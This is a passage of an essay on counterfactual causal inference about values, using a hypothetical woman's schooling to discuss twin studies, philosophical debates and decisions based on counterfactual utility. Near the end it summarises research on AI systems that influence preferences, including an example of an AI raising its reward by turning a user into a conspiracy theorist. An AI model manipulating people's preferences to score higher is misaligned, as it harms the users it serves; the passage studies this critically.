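Bodik cites a range of 0.5 to 0.7 from the data on newborn twins as an example of what detailed measurements can show. But in the table in Bodik and colleagues' earlier paper, correlations of 0.60 to 0.70 came from directly comparing the twins in each pair. When the researchers hid one twin's outcome and relied on detailed measurements, the lower limits were only 0.35 to 0.46. Without the assumption about the leftover parts, the lower limits fell to between −0.25 and −0.02, so a negative correlation was possible.

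Bodik also writes that the correlation was positive in over 30 real datasets and typically above 0.5. Nobody can observe both of a person's potential outcomes, but thirty of these datasets come from drug studies in which the same people took two formulations at different times. These studies measured how much of the drug reached the blood. As in the migraine comparison described earlier, the two measurements can stand in for the two potential outcomes if the first dose has worn off.

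Bodik and colleagues found correlations above 0.5 in 25 of the 30 datasets, with an average of 0.74. But 15 of the datasets are simulated, heavily edited or derived from simulated ones, and a few have identical results. All 30 come from a public collection for testing software. Bodik and colleagues call the correlations "descriptive proxies".

All 15 real datasets have correlations above 0.57, which is good evidence that people's bodies handle two versions of a drug in similar ways. It is very weak evidence about values, because manufacturers design the two versions to behave alike, whereas a communal school and an ordinary one are meant to be different.

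### Identical twins raised differently

Twins could provide better evidence. Imagine a trial with many pairs of identical twins, in which a lottery sends one twin from each pair to a communal school and the other to an ordinary one. S stands for everything the twins share, such as their genes and their home before they started school. If their other influences are independent and neither twin affects the other, the covariance between the twins' scores is

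Cov(m_0(S), m_1(S)),

where m_0(S) and m_1(S) are now the average scores for people with the same S. This is the same kind of term that the temperament test provided. To get the covariance between one person's two potential preferences, we have to add the part that is specific to each person, E[Cov(Y_0, Y_1 | S)].

The twins' covariance is therefore a lower limit on the within-person covariance only if the person-specific parts are not negatively related on average, and they might be. Suppose one twin falls seriously ill at nine. In an ordinary school, she might learn to rely on herself, while in a communal school, her classmates might look after her and leave her with a lasting sense of obligation. The same illness would then lower her score if she went to the ordinary school and raise it if she went to the communal one.

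Twins who attend the same kind of school would show how much person-specific influences could matter. Suppose their scores have a correlation of 0.8, while those of twins in different kinds of school have a correlation of 0.5. Person-specific influences then account for 20% of the variance in each kind of school, so they can raise or lower the 0.5 correlation by at most 0.2. Ana's ρ would lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and if scores are jointly normal, her expected score after communal schooling would be between −0.2 and 0.2. The trial would narrow the answer a great deal, but it would not reveal what any particular person would have valued after the other kind of schooling.

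Existing twin studies provide only parts of this. Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed all published twin studies of values and found that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in most studies and for most values, which points to genetic influence (*Beyond culture and the family*, 2020). Some of the evidence comes from children. Knafo and Spinath studied 271 German twin pairs aged seven to eleven (*Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*), and Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam studied 174 pairs of seven-year-olds in Israel (*Values in Middle Childhood*).

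Twins who grow up together correspond to the pairs in our imaginary trial who attend the same kind of school. They can show how large the person-specific part is, but not whether the same genes would lead to similar values after a very different upbringing. The German study of political attitudes described earlier estimated how much people's attitudes differed because of influences that family members do not share. If its corrected figures also held within each of two upbringings, a person's own ρ could differ from the correlation between differently raised twins by at most 0.14 for authoritarianism and 0.37 for social dominance, but we would still need to know that correlation to estimate ρ.

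Twins who grew up in separate homes are closer to what we need. The book *Born Together* describes the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, which included 137 pairs, and covers its findings on religiosity, work values, authoritarianism and social attitudes. As part of that study, McGue, Bouchard and colleagues gave a 28-item questionnaire about social attitudes to 345 people, including twins, their spouses and friends (*Evidence for the construct validity and heritability of the Wilson–Patterson conservatism scale*, 2003).

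But a correlation between separated twins averages over whatever homes they grew up in. Some pairs may have had very similar homes, which would make their values more alike than those of twins raised in sharply different ways. To learn about strict and relaxed upbringings, for instance, researchers would need enough pairs with one twin in each, and even then, the twins were not randomly assigned to their homes.

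Twins may also influence each other, including after they are reunited. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026), in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, studied the part of American twins' earnings that depends on which firm they work for. When they excluded twins who worked at the same firm, the estimated genetic influence on this part fell substantially. If twins who stay in touch also adopt each other's values, the correlation between their values will be too high to serve as a lower limit on ρ.

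### Trying several correlations

Since no data of this kind exist for Ana's two schools, the best we can do is see how the answer changes with ρ. Bodik and colleagues recommend choosing a plausible range, narrowing it with any available evidence and reporting results for several values within it. If we think that lasting traits matter a good deal in both schools but don't determine everything, we might try correlations from 0.3 to 0.9:

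| ρ | Expected score | 90% range | Probability of scoring above −1 | Probability of scoring above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | −1.4 to 1.8 | 90% | 48% |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | −1.4 to 1.2 | 87% | 33% |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | −1.1 to 0.3 | 92% | 7% |

The probability that Ana would have put community first, which requires a score above 0.25, depends heavily on the correlation, ranging from very low to almost 50%. The probability that she would have cared more about community than she does now, which requires a score above −1, varies little and is at least about 87% for every correlation from −1 to 1.

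That second result depends on the assumption that the scores are jointly normal. Without it, the trial sets no useful limit on her score, as the section on bounds showed.

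## Is there a fact about what the person would have valued?

Each correlation gives a different answer for Ana, and we can't tell from the trial which one is right. Concluding that none of them is right confuses three separate claims: that we don't know what Ana would have valued, that we couldn't learn this from any data of a certain kind, and that there is no fact to know.

Nobody knows how many people in Ana's street put community first, but someone could find out by asking them. If Ana has forgotten what she dreamed the night before her sixth birthday, there may be no evidence of it, but she still either had a dream or didn't. There is no fact about whether Hamlet had an even number of hairs, because nothing in the play or the world makes either answer true.

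The proofs in the earlier sections show that experiments can't determine what Ana would have valued after different schooling, just as they can't recover the forgotten dream. The proofs can't show that there is no fact to find, as with Hamlet's hair, because every model they use gives each person a definite value after each kind of schooling. The no-effect model and the reversal model both give an answer for Ana, though the answers differ.

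### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid thinks causal inference should do without such answers. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), he objects that we can never observe counterfactual outcomes or check our assumptions about them, though our conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He also proposes a rule he calls Jeffreys's Law, under which two mathematically different models should lead to the same conclusions if observation cannot distinguish them. The three populations behind our trial break this rule, because they predict the same results but give different answers for Ana.

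Dawid proposes keeping the two separate distributions and dropping the pair (Y_0, Y_1). Parents can compare 60% with 40% without asking how the same child would have turned out in both schools. *Personalised Decision-Making* (2023), which he wrote with Stephen Senn, describes the view he rejects, that both potential outcomes exist before treatment, much as a blood type does, and that the treatment cannot affect them.

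The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) agrees with the criticism that the joint distribution of the two outcomes is metaphysical, but points out that data can refute claims about each outcome separately, such as that 80% of pupils would hold the value after communal schooling. It also says that data can't refute any statement about the joint distribution. That is too strong. Our trial would refute the claim that half of all people would hold the value either way, because only 40% hold it after ordinary schooling.

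Dawid later conceded that some form of counterfactual reasoning appears unavoidable for questions about the causes of effects, such as when a court has to decide what made someone ill. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2016) separates these from questions about the effects of causes, which experiments can study. The paper still puts the "answers" to questions like the court's in quotation marks. Ana's question is about the causes of effects, because it starts from the values she already has.

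### Pearl's reply

Pearl (2000) answers Dawid with Ohm's law in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*. Suppose a resistor carries 2 amps at 10 volts. The law implies that the voltage would have been 15 if the current had been 3 amps. Nobody can pass both currents through the resistor at the same moment, but engineers can easily test the law.

For people, the corresponding law is the function y = f(x, u). If u includes everything that affects Ana's values, the function gives her one of the four response types. Pearl admits that this looks "horridly fatalistic" if u is only a person's name, as if Ana were doomed to one response. It looks more natural if u covers every biological and psychological influence on her, including those that arise after she starts school. Randomness then reflects our ignorance of these influences, and the claim that Ana would have put community first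 is either true or false.

Pearl also argues that Dawid's warning defeats itself, because mistaken conclusions about counterfactuals can do harm only if they have practical consequences, and we can use those consequences to test them. For example, the claim that aspirin cured someone's headache implies that it will probably help with the next one. Researchers can check this by following people through many headaches, provided the people themselves don't change.

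Ana has only one childhood, so this test is not available for her. The comparison with a resistor is also weaker than it looks, because engineers can pass a second current through the same resistor. Pearl himself advises choosing theories freely but asking only testable questions, and by that standard Ana's question is doubtful.

According to *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012), data identify every counterfactual in a linear model, so no counterfactual is metaphysical if we can justify assuming linearity. But a linear model of Ana's score with additive noise assumes a cross-world correlation of 1, which we can't justify from a trial.

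A claim can be true even if nobody can test it. Dawid's argument gives scientists a reason not to rely on claims about what Ana would have valued, but those claims could still be true or false. They would be neither only if the mechanisms that form values did not determine what hers would have been.

### Keeping to one world at a time

James Robins and Thomas Richardson take a position between Dawid's and Pearl's. They use potential outcomes but try to avoid assumptions about how one person's outcomes in different worlds are related. Their single-world intervention graphs split the variable we set into two parts. For Ana, one part is the school her family would choose, and the other is the school we impose. Every variable that the imposed school influences is labeled with that school, as in Y_1. As Wang and colleagues explain, Y_0 and Y_1 never appear in the same graph.

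A graph of this kind can represent the earlier finding that 40% of children from ordinary-school families would hold the value after communal schooling, because that figure involves only the family's choice and Y_1. Ana's question also involves Y_0, so it is a cross-world question.

Wang and colleagues show how many assumptions a standard structural model adds. Suppose parents are either communally minded or not, a child goes to one of two schools, and the child later holds the value or doesn't. A full description of a family then has seven yes-or-no entries:

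- the parents' outlook (one entry)
- the school the child would attend under each outlook (two entries)
- the value the child would hold under each combination of outlook and school (four entries)

There are 2⁷ = 128 possible descriptions. Their probabilities add to 1, so a model has 127 free numbers. If we assume no unmeasured confounding, 123 remain. If we assume that the background factors behind the three variables are independent, 1 + 3 + 15 = 19 remain.

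Estimating an average effect does not require the 104 additional restrictions. One of them is that the school a child would attend if the parents were communally minded is unrelated to the value the child would hold if the parents weren't. No trial can check this, because the same parents can't have both outlooks. Even the model with 19 free numbers does not settle Ana's case, because it allows any relationship between the values she would hold after each kind of schooling.

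Robins and Richardson's caution is compatible with Ana's question having an answer. But someone who keeps to single worlds cannot assume monotonicity, because it compares the same person's values after two upbringings. They also cannot use the usual formula for how communal schooling would affect pupils who kept the friends they would have made at an ordinary school.

### If chance decides

Pearl's defence requires deterministic mechanisms. Suppose instead that every child has a 60% chance of coming to put community first under communal schooling and a 40% chance under ordinary schooling, and that no other fact about the children or their surroundings changes these chances. Ana then has no hidden response type. The 60% chance does not reflect our ignorance, because even someone who knew every fact about her and every law of nature could not predict with more certainty whether communal schooling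 would lead her to put community first.

Lin (2024), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, explains the difference with cards. In the usual potential-outcomes model, nature gives each person one face-down card per treatment, with the outcome printed on the face, and turns over only the card for the treatment the person gets. In a chance model, each person instead has a shuffled deck for each treatment. Ana's deck for communal schooling might have 60 cards marked "community" and 40 marked "career". Nature never drew from it, so there is no fact about which card she would have got.

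People can also have different decks. Suppose half of all children have an 80% chance of holding the value after communal schooling and a 60% chance after ordinary schooling. For the other half, the chances are 40% and 20%. A trial would again find 60% and 40%. Ana lacks the value after ordinary schooling, which is twice as likely for a child in the second half as for one in the first (80% against 40%). She therefore has a one-third probability of belonging to the first half, and the probability that she would have held the value after communal schooling is

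⅓ × 0.8 + ⅔ × 0.4 = 0.53.

This figure reflects both our ignorance and chance. Whether Ana's chance would have been 80% or 40% is a fact we don't know, but there is no further fact about how things would have turned out.

*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) develops this idea into a general theory. Beckers agrees with Dawid that we should not assume determinism everywhere, and with Pearl that counterfactuals are meaningful. The theory applies to models that contain only real features of the world and are causally complete, meaning they leave out nothing that influences the outcome.

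Before Ana starts school, such a model gives the chances for each kind of schooling. Once she has gone to an ordinary school and come out putting her career first, we know how the process in that school turned out, so we replace its chances with certainty. The communal process never ran, and its chances stay as they were. If everyone has the same chances, then

P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0) = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.6.

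This is the same as treating her two potential preferences as independent. Beckers finds this assumption on both sides of the dispute, since Dawid suggested it briefly in 2000 and Robins and Greenland used it when defending counterfactuals. It also appears in Gelman and Mikhaeil's recent Russian roulette example, where a player chooses between a gun with six chambers and one with seven, each with a single bullet. If a player spins the six-chamber gun and dies, the probability that the player would have survived with the seven-chamber gun is 6/7, because we learn nothing from the fatal spin about a spin that never took place.

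As *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* notes, frameworks like this drop the requirement that every counterfactual question have a unique solution. Gong, Lu and Zhang (2024), in *Distribution-consistency Structural Causal Models*, go further and let chance produce a different outcome even when nothing else changes. They imagine someone of average ability who gets a very high exam score by luck, and ask what that person would have scored on a retake under identical conditions. They think an average score is the more reasonable prediction. By the same reasoning, Ana might have put community first even if she had gone to the same ordinary school. That is a sensible answer about a rerun of her childhood, but people who ask what a different school would have changed usually take the childhood she had as given.

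### Is there really any chance left?

Even if quantum physics involves real chance, this doesn't show that chance has much influence on what a child comes to value. Beckers argues that chance can also appear in a complete model of a deterministic world. Suppose there were only three temperaments, with no finer differences within any of them, and that calmness always led people to put community first, boldness career, and shyness faith. In a model that records only whether a child is calm, calm children certainly put community first, while the others have some probability of putting career first and some of putting faith first.

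To remove the chance, we would need another variable that separates the two outcomes among children who aren't calm. Beckers requires that every combination of the variables' values be possible, so the new variable would also have to divide calm children into two kinds. But we assumed that calm children do not differ in any way, so no real feature of the world can be that variable.

A defender of definite answers can reply that we should record all three temperaments. The coarse model gives no definite answer for a child who isn't calm, but there is one, because the child is in fact bold or shy. Beckers answers that nobody has a non-circular criterion for choosing the right variables. That makes it hard to defend determinism for every model, but it doesn't show that Ana's values were left to chance.

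Vagueness is a better reason for doubt. Beckers notes that concepts in social science and everyday language have no agreed translation into microscopic facts. Nobody has decided exactly which patterns of thought and behavior count as putting community first, or what makes a school communal. If Ana would have become devoted to her neighbors but indifferent to her town, or would have put community first in some communal schools but not others, a complete history of every atom would not settle the question as we asked it, though a more precise question might have an answer.

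Even if real chance is involved, we can't infer Ana's 0.6 from the trial, because the trial does not show whether everyone has the same deck. If the decks differ as in the example above, the answer is 53%. Beckers acknowledges that finding a causally complete set of variables may be very hard, which limits the theory's practical use mainly to systems that people build, such as computer programs.

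### Choosing an answer openly

A structural model can be reduced to a simple form that Wang and colleagues call its canonical representation. For schooling and values, the background factor U_Y becomes the pair (Y_0, Y_1), and the function g picks the entry for the school the child attends. Ana's pair is (0, ?), where the question mark stands for the unobserved entry.

The dispute is about whether anything real corresponds to the question mark. According to Beckers, Pearl has written that such a variable may stand either for a person's identity or for the person's relevant characteristics. Ana's characteristics are part of the world, but a label that only identifies her doesn't explain how she would have responded. If no characteristic of Ana or her surroundings determines the missing entry, a 1 written there reflects our notation rather than a fact about her.

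De Lara proposes separating a model into two parts. The first is the distributions of outcomes after each treatment, which experiments can usually test. The second is a counterfactual conception, a rule for how the same person's outcomes under different treatments are linked, which experiments can't test. A researcher can therefore change the rule without contradicting any experimental result.

In the earlier drug example, Alice's health at the higher dose would have been 6.9 if people keep their rank, and 12.6 if the ranking reverses. De Lara also considers a conception in between, where outcomes are more closely linked for doses that are closer together. The correlation between outcomes at doses a distance d apart is e^(−d²/8). For doses of 4 and 6 this is about 0.61, which makes Alice's expected health about 8.0. A similar rule for upbringings would make Ana's values after two similar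 communal schools more alike than her values after a communal school and a convent.

De Lara calls the choice arbitrary but wants to keep counterfactuals, because concepts such as harm and fairness to an individual depend on them. A chosen conception could be mistaken if the mechanisms are deterministic, because then only one conception is correct, although we may never find out which. If nothing determines the link, a conception is a convention, and its defenders have to argue that it suits their purpose.

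### "She would" and "she would not"

Philosophers have a similar debate about two sentences:

- If Ana had gone to a communal school, she would have put community first.
- If Ana had gone to a communal school, she would not have put community first.

Conditional excluded middle is the principle that either "if raised differently, the person would have valued this" or "if raised differently, the person would not have valued this" must be true. Robert Stalnaker accepted this principle in 1968, and David Lewis rejected it in 1973.

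Lin sets out an influential argument for Lewis's side. If Ana would have had a 60% chance of putting community first, she could have turned out either way. But if she could have ended up without that value, it is false that she would have held it. By the same reasoning, it is also false that she would not have held it.

This argument seems to prove too much. If physics gives a dropped cup some minute chance of not reaching the floor, the argument implies that it is false that the cup would have fallen if someone had let go of it. Nearly everything people say about what would have happened would be false for the same reason. Stalnaker's view fits ordinary speech better. If two friends bet on whether Ana would have put community first, it is natural to think that one of them is right, even if nobody can ever settle the bet.

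On Stalnaker's theory, we judge a counterfactual by a single selected possible world, where Ana either holds the value or doesn't. If the facts don't favor a world where she holds it over one where she doesn't, it is indeterminate which world is selected. "She would have held it or she would not have" is then true whichever world is selected, but neither half is definitely true. So conditional excluded middle does not guarantee a fact about what Ana would have valued.

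Success in science might seem to support the principle. Lin considers the method that earned Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens half of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Economics. Suppose a lottery offers children places at a communal school, 80% of the selected children accept, and nobody else gets in. Later, 56% of the selected children and 40% of the others hold the value. Dividing the 16-point difference by 0.8 gives 20 points, which is usually interpreted as the average effect of attending on children who would attend if selected and not otherwise. This interpretation assumes that every child, including those not selected, either would or would not have accepted a place.

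Lin then proves that the calculation also works if each child has only some chance of accepting. The 20 points are then an average of how much communal schooling changes each child's chance of holding the value, weighted by how much an offer raises that child's chance of attending. Both versions assume, among other things, that an offer makes no child less likely to attend. Since the method works with decks as well as single cards, its success is no evidence for conditional excluded middle.

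### Would she still be Ana?

Even if there is a definite answer, it may seem to be about somebody else. A woman who had spent her childhood cooking and studying in groups might have different friends, memories and ambitions from Ana's.

In one sense, Ana is plainly the same person in both histories. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that people could not have had a different biological origin, but could have led very different lives. Both of Ana's histories begin with the same child, who goes to a different school in each. She would still be the same person if she had been adopted at birth. But if her parents had emigrated years before she was conceived, they would almost certainly have had a different child, and there would be no Ana whose values we could ask about.

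Other philosophers give origins less weight. Derek Parfit argued that what matters in a person's survival is psychological continuity, the persistence over time of things like memories, intentions and character traits. If we apply this standard across alternative histories, the two women are only weakly connected. Each is continuous with the same small child, but neither remembers the other's youth or shares the plans that grew out of it. Lewis held that claims about what Ana would have done are about her counterparts, people in other possible worlds who resemble her in the ways that matter. Which ways matter depends on the context, so his approach leaves more room for judgement.

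When people convert, lose their faith or abandon a cause, their families regard them as the same people with changed values. This counts against the stronger claim that Ana's deepest values are part of what makes her Ana, so that a woman without them could not be her. If that were true, no one could survive losing such a value.

When we ask how a child would have turned out, the child need only be the same person in both histories, as when we ask how Ana's life would have gone without her illness at nine. If the answer is supposed to reveal what Ana herself really cares about, the actual and hypothetical Ana must be more closely related, and this relation weakens the earlier their histories separate. An Ana who had changed schools at sixteen would share the actual Ana's childhood memories and many of her attachments, while an Ana adopted by another family at birth would share none of her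 memories.

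## Do decisions need the individual counterfactual?

Suppose a town council must choose a school for children who have not started yet, and wants as many of them as possible to grow up putting community first. Of every 100 children, 60 would do so after communal schooling and 40 after ordinary schooling, so the council should choose the communal school. The council does not need to know whether that school would change the values of 20 children or of all 100, because the totals are the same either way.

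Another council might object more strongly to turning a child against the value than to failing to instill it. Let q again be the share of children who would hold the value only without communal schooling. The communal school then adds the value for 0.2 + q of the children and removes it for q. If the council counts each loss as heavily as 1 + λ gains, the communal school's advantage is

(0.2 + q) − (1 + λ)q = 0.2 − λq.

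If gains and losses count equally, λ is 0 and q does not affect the advantage. If a loss counts as much as three gains, λ is 2, and the advantage is 0.2 when q is 0 but −0.6 when q is 0.4. The trial results are consistent with both values of q, so this council cannot determine from them which school to choose.

### When the missing share drops out

More generally, let w(Y_0, Y_1) be the utility of sending a child with those two potential preferences to the communal school. If w is a sum of one term for each potential preference, a(Y_0) + b(Y_1), then

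E[w(Y_0, Y_1)] = E[a(Y_0)] + E[b(Y_1)].

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, however closely the two terms are related. A trial of both schools provides both averages.

For any other utility, q matters. In our trial, the expected utility is

(0.4 − q)w(1,1) + (0.2 + q)w(0,1) + q·w(1,0) + (0.4 − q)w(0,0).

The terms in q cancel only if w(0,1) + w(1,0) = w(1,1) + w(0,0), and every utility that satisfies this equation is a sum of the kind above. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) prove the same result for any number of options and outcome levels, assuming no unmeasured confounding.

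They also show that with two options, such a sum always ranks policies the same way as some ordinary utility, which depends only on the choice and what actually happens, but with three options it may not. Their example is a judge who can release, supervise or detain someone awaiting trial. Suppose the judge considers it bad to supervise a person who would have committed no crime if released, and worse to detain that person. The comparison between supervision and detention then depends on how people behave when released, which an ordinary utility doesn't take into account. Data on all three options are still enough to rank policies, unless the judge also wants an extra penalty for releasing someone whom supervision would have kept from crime, because that penalty depends on the same person's behavior under two options.

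### Is it coherent to care about what would have happened?

Maximizing a utility that depends on unrealized outcomes can lead to strange choices. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show this with the earlier choice between a six-chamber gun and a seven-chamber gun. In their example, the player earns one point for surviving with the six-chamber gun when the seven-chamber gun would have killed them, and half a point for surviving with the seven-chamber gun when the six-chamber gun would have killed them. If the two outcomes are independent, the six-chamber gun earns 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 points on average and the seven-chamber gun earns ½ × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42. The six-chamber gun therefore has the higher expected utility, even though it is more likely to kill the player.

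Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is to treat each potential outcome as random and apply the utility to the chances of survival. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that this can be done in more than one way. Two formulas that agree whenever the player certainly lives or certainly dies can lead to different choices of gun once we put probabilities into them.

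They also argue that the advice is strange only because the utility doesn't suit the game. A judge could face the same numbers, with cash bail replacing the seven-chamber gun and release replacing the other gun. Bail would then prevent a new arrest for 14% of people and cause one for another 12%. A judge who thinks it much worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably choose release.

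In their main result, Koch and colleagues prove that counterfactual utilities satisfy all the conditions John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set for rational preferences in 1944. These require, for example, that a person can compare any two prospects and does not rank them in a circle. The result holds if a prospect includes the choice and every potential outcome, not just the one that occurs.

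Comparing options two at a time by their actual outcomes can still produce circular rankings. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three hypothetical options for treating tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for at least half. But no treatment does better than weak antibiotics for at least two thirds. A doctor who always switches to whatever helps at least as many patients as it harms could end up choosing a drug that leaves most patients worse off than no drug. Koch and colleagues avoid the circle by evaluating all three options together, although the ranking of two options may then depend on the third.

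Coherence is a modest requirement, since many coherent utilities are unwise. The proof removes one objection to the council that gives extra weight to losses, but the council still has to justify that weight and learn enough about q.

### The dispute in medicine

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, think doctors should ignore such weights. If 49% of similar patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it, any rule that leaves some of them untreated produces fewer recoveries than treating them all, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to call such a rule ethical. Their argument is decisive for someone who cares only about the number of recoveries, but people who give extra weight to harm have already rejected that aim.

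On the other side, Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that bounds on individual effects can be narrow enough to guide treatment. In one of their examples, a drug lowers men's death rate by 28 percentage points, but combining a trial with a survey shows that 21% of men would die if they took it and survive if they didn't. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reach the same warning without using individual counterfactuals. They group the men by whether they would have chosen the drug themselves. The drug raises the death rate by 70 points among those who would not have chosen it and lowers the rate by 70 points among the rest.

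They prove that the two methods always agree about whether the data show that anyone is harmed. In our combined survey and trial, communal schooling raises the share who hold the value by 20 points in both kinds of family, so neither method shows that it turns anyone against the value. But the schooling could still turn up to 20% of children against it, and a council that gives extra weight to losses needs to know how large that share might be.

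The council may need only an upper limit on how many children would lose the value, as Watson and Beckers point out. If a loss counts as much as two gains, the worst case is a tie, with 40% of children gaining the value and 20% losing it, so the communal school is never the worse choice. If a loss counts as much as three gains, the worst case favors the ordinary school and the council has no clear answer. Assuming that communal schooling lowers no child's *chance* of holding the value reduces the limit on losses to 15%, which is still too high to settle the choice. In a medical example with the same triple weight, that assumption reduces the limit on harm from 16% to 11.5%, which is enough to justify treatment because the threshold is 14%.

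If every child had a 50% chance of holding the value after either kind of schooling, and the two outcomes were independent, a quarter of children would hold it only without communal schooling, even though the choice of school would not change any child's chance of holding it. Someone who believes that chance plays a large part in forming values should therefore give such losses less extra weight.

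### Preferences adapted to deprivation

In some theories, whether a preference deserves respect depends on what the person would have wanted with a different history. In the fable behind Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983), a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. People who grow up with few opportunities may similarly stop wanting what they can't have. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences at face value when inequality has shaped them.

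Suppose that in a trial of scholarships, 80% of girls who stay in school later want to study further, compared with 30% of those who leave at twelve. A government that wants to know whether scholarships raise ambition needs only these population figures.

Mira left school at twelve and says she has no wish to study. Anyone who discounts her preference *because* she would have wanted something else with more schooling is making a claim about her individually. With more schooling, at least 50 of every 70 women like her would have wanted to study, so the probability that she would have is between 71% and 100%. In this case the population figures are nearly enough to settle whether the claim is true of her.

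They don't settle whether to discount Mira's preference. Staying in school shapes what girls want just as leaving does, so we need a reason to trust one set of preferences more than the other. Deprivation alone isn't enough, since a woman who cares about the poor because she grew up poor is not mistaken. A better reason might be that Mira never had the chance to find out what studying is like. That reason depends on her actual history, and a free course would address it without anyone deciding what she would have wanted.

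### A person's good and the selves she could become

In *Preference-formation and personal good* (2006), the philosopher Connie Rosati writes that our conflicting preferences represent different selves we could become, and that our practical task is to form a coherent, stable and attractive ordering of aims. For Ana, this means learning how various choices would change her from now on and judging which of the resulting selves is worth becoming. The values she would have had after a different childhood might suggest a possibility, but they have no special authority.

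*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) discusses a different idea, that we could evaluate our options well if we had enough information about all of them at once. On such a theory, Ana's good depends on what she would want if she fully understood the lives open to her. This is an individual counterfactual, but it changes her information, not her upbringing. The two can be hard to separate, because to understand from the inside what communal life means to someone who grew up with it, Ana might need that person's attachments, and then she would no longer be judging by her own attachments.

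### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal for a very advanced AI based on what all of humanity would want under better conditions. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together", among other things, and then look for wishes on which people converge. Yudkowsky's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists greater knowledge, faster thought, better self-knowledge and more self-control, but not a different upbringing.

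"Grown up farther together" could mean developing further from where people are now, which would make it a prediction about the future. If it means having had a different childhood, the AI may still not need to know what each person would have valued. In all three populations that fit our trial's results, exactly 60 out of 100 adults from the ordinary schools would have put community first after communal schooling, though the populations differ in which 60. An AI that only counts how many people would share a wish could use that figure. An AI would need individual answers if it gave each person a veto or had to act on one person's behalf.

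The population figure would itself be hard to obtain. A trial that sends some children to communal schools shows how they develop in a society where most people had ordinary schooling, not what people would value if everyone had gone to communal schools.

Someone also has to choose the upbringing. They can't base that choice on how much people's values converge, because strict enough indoctrination might produce more agreement than any good school. To rule out indoctrination, we need a view about which ways of forming values are legitimate, and people's views on that depend partly on how they grew up.

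### AI systems that influence preferences

The same problem arises when an AI changes people's preferences while trying to satisfy them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making in which a system repeatedly observes a situation, acts and receives a reward. In the extended model, each action can also change the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so an action can be good by the standards of one state and bad by those of another.

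In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them, so he rates the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one 100. If the AI adds up the ratings Bob gives at each moment, converting him produces a higher total by the third step. No policy is best by both Bob's original standards and his new ones.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an aligned system should maximize:

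| Notion | Whose standards count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still reward influence |
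| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if preferences develop as they would without the AI | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Can still reward influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One chosen set of preferences | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, each of which must do at least as well as without the AI | Often allows only inaction |

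All eight notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful in many settings. They count coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward. Choosing the right preferences would not remove every problem, because a person's preferences can change once they are satisfied. In their example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, so an AI that served his original ambition would make him miserable.

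These results assume that we know every reward function and how each action changes the person. So even if we knew everything Ana would have valued after every possible upbringing, that would not settle which of those values should count.

The model's definition of influence also leaves out the individual counterfactual. An AI influences someone if it changes the *probabilities* of the ways that person's preferences could develop. Suppose half of a company's users would support some policy without the AI, and the AI reverses every user's opinion. If the company applied this test to its users as a group, it would find no influence, just as a trial finds no effect in the earlier reversal model.

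More recently, Kanwal and Tran argue that alignment should govern how preferences develop over time, instead of satisfying them as they are. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, which can conflict and change at different speeds. They say an AI's influence should keep people's values coherent, well informed and free of manipulation, and that people should endorse the changes on reflection. These conditions would rule out Bob's conversion if it depended on false beliefs. But two good upbringings might both meet them, since Ana could have endorsed her values on reflection after either school.

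### Four ways for Ana to choose

Suppose Ana has to choose between a promotion and a job running a community center. She worries that her schooling made her too fond of her career, so she decides to take the job that fits the values she would have had after communal schooling. Wrongly choosing either job would be equally bad, so she should choose the center if the probability that she would have put community first is above 50%, and the promotion if it is below. The earlier bounds put that probability between 25% and 50% if her parents chose her school, and between 33% and 100% if a lottery did.

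| Approach | Parents chose her school | A lottery chose her school |
|---|---|---|
| Act only if the whole range agrees | Promotion | No answer |
| Minimize the worst regret | Promotion | Community center |
| Assume nobody turns against the value | Promotion (25%) | Promotion (33%) |
| Assume her potential preferences are independent | Promotion (40%) | Community center (60%) |
| Rely on what she now endorses | Her considered choice | Her considered choice |

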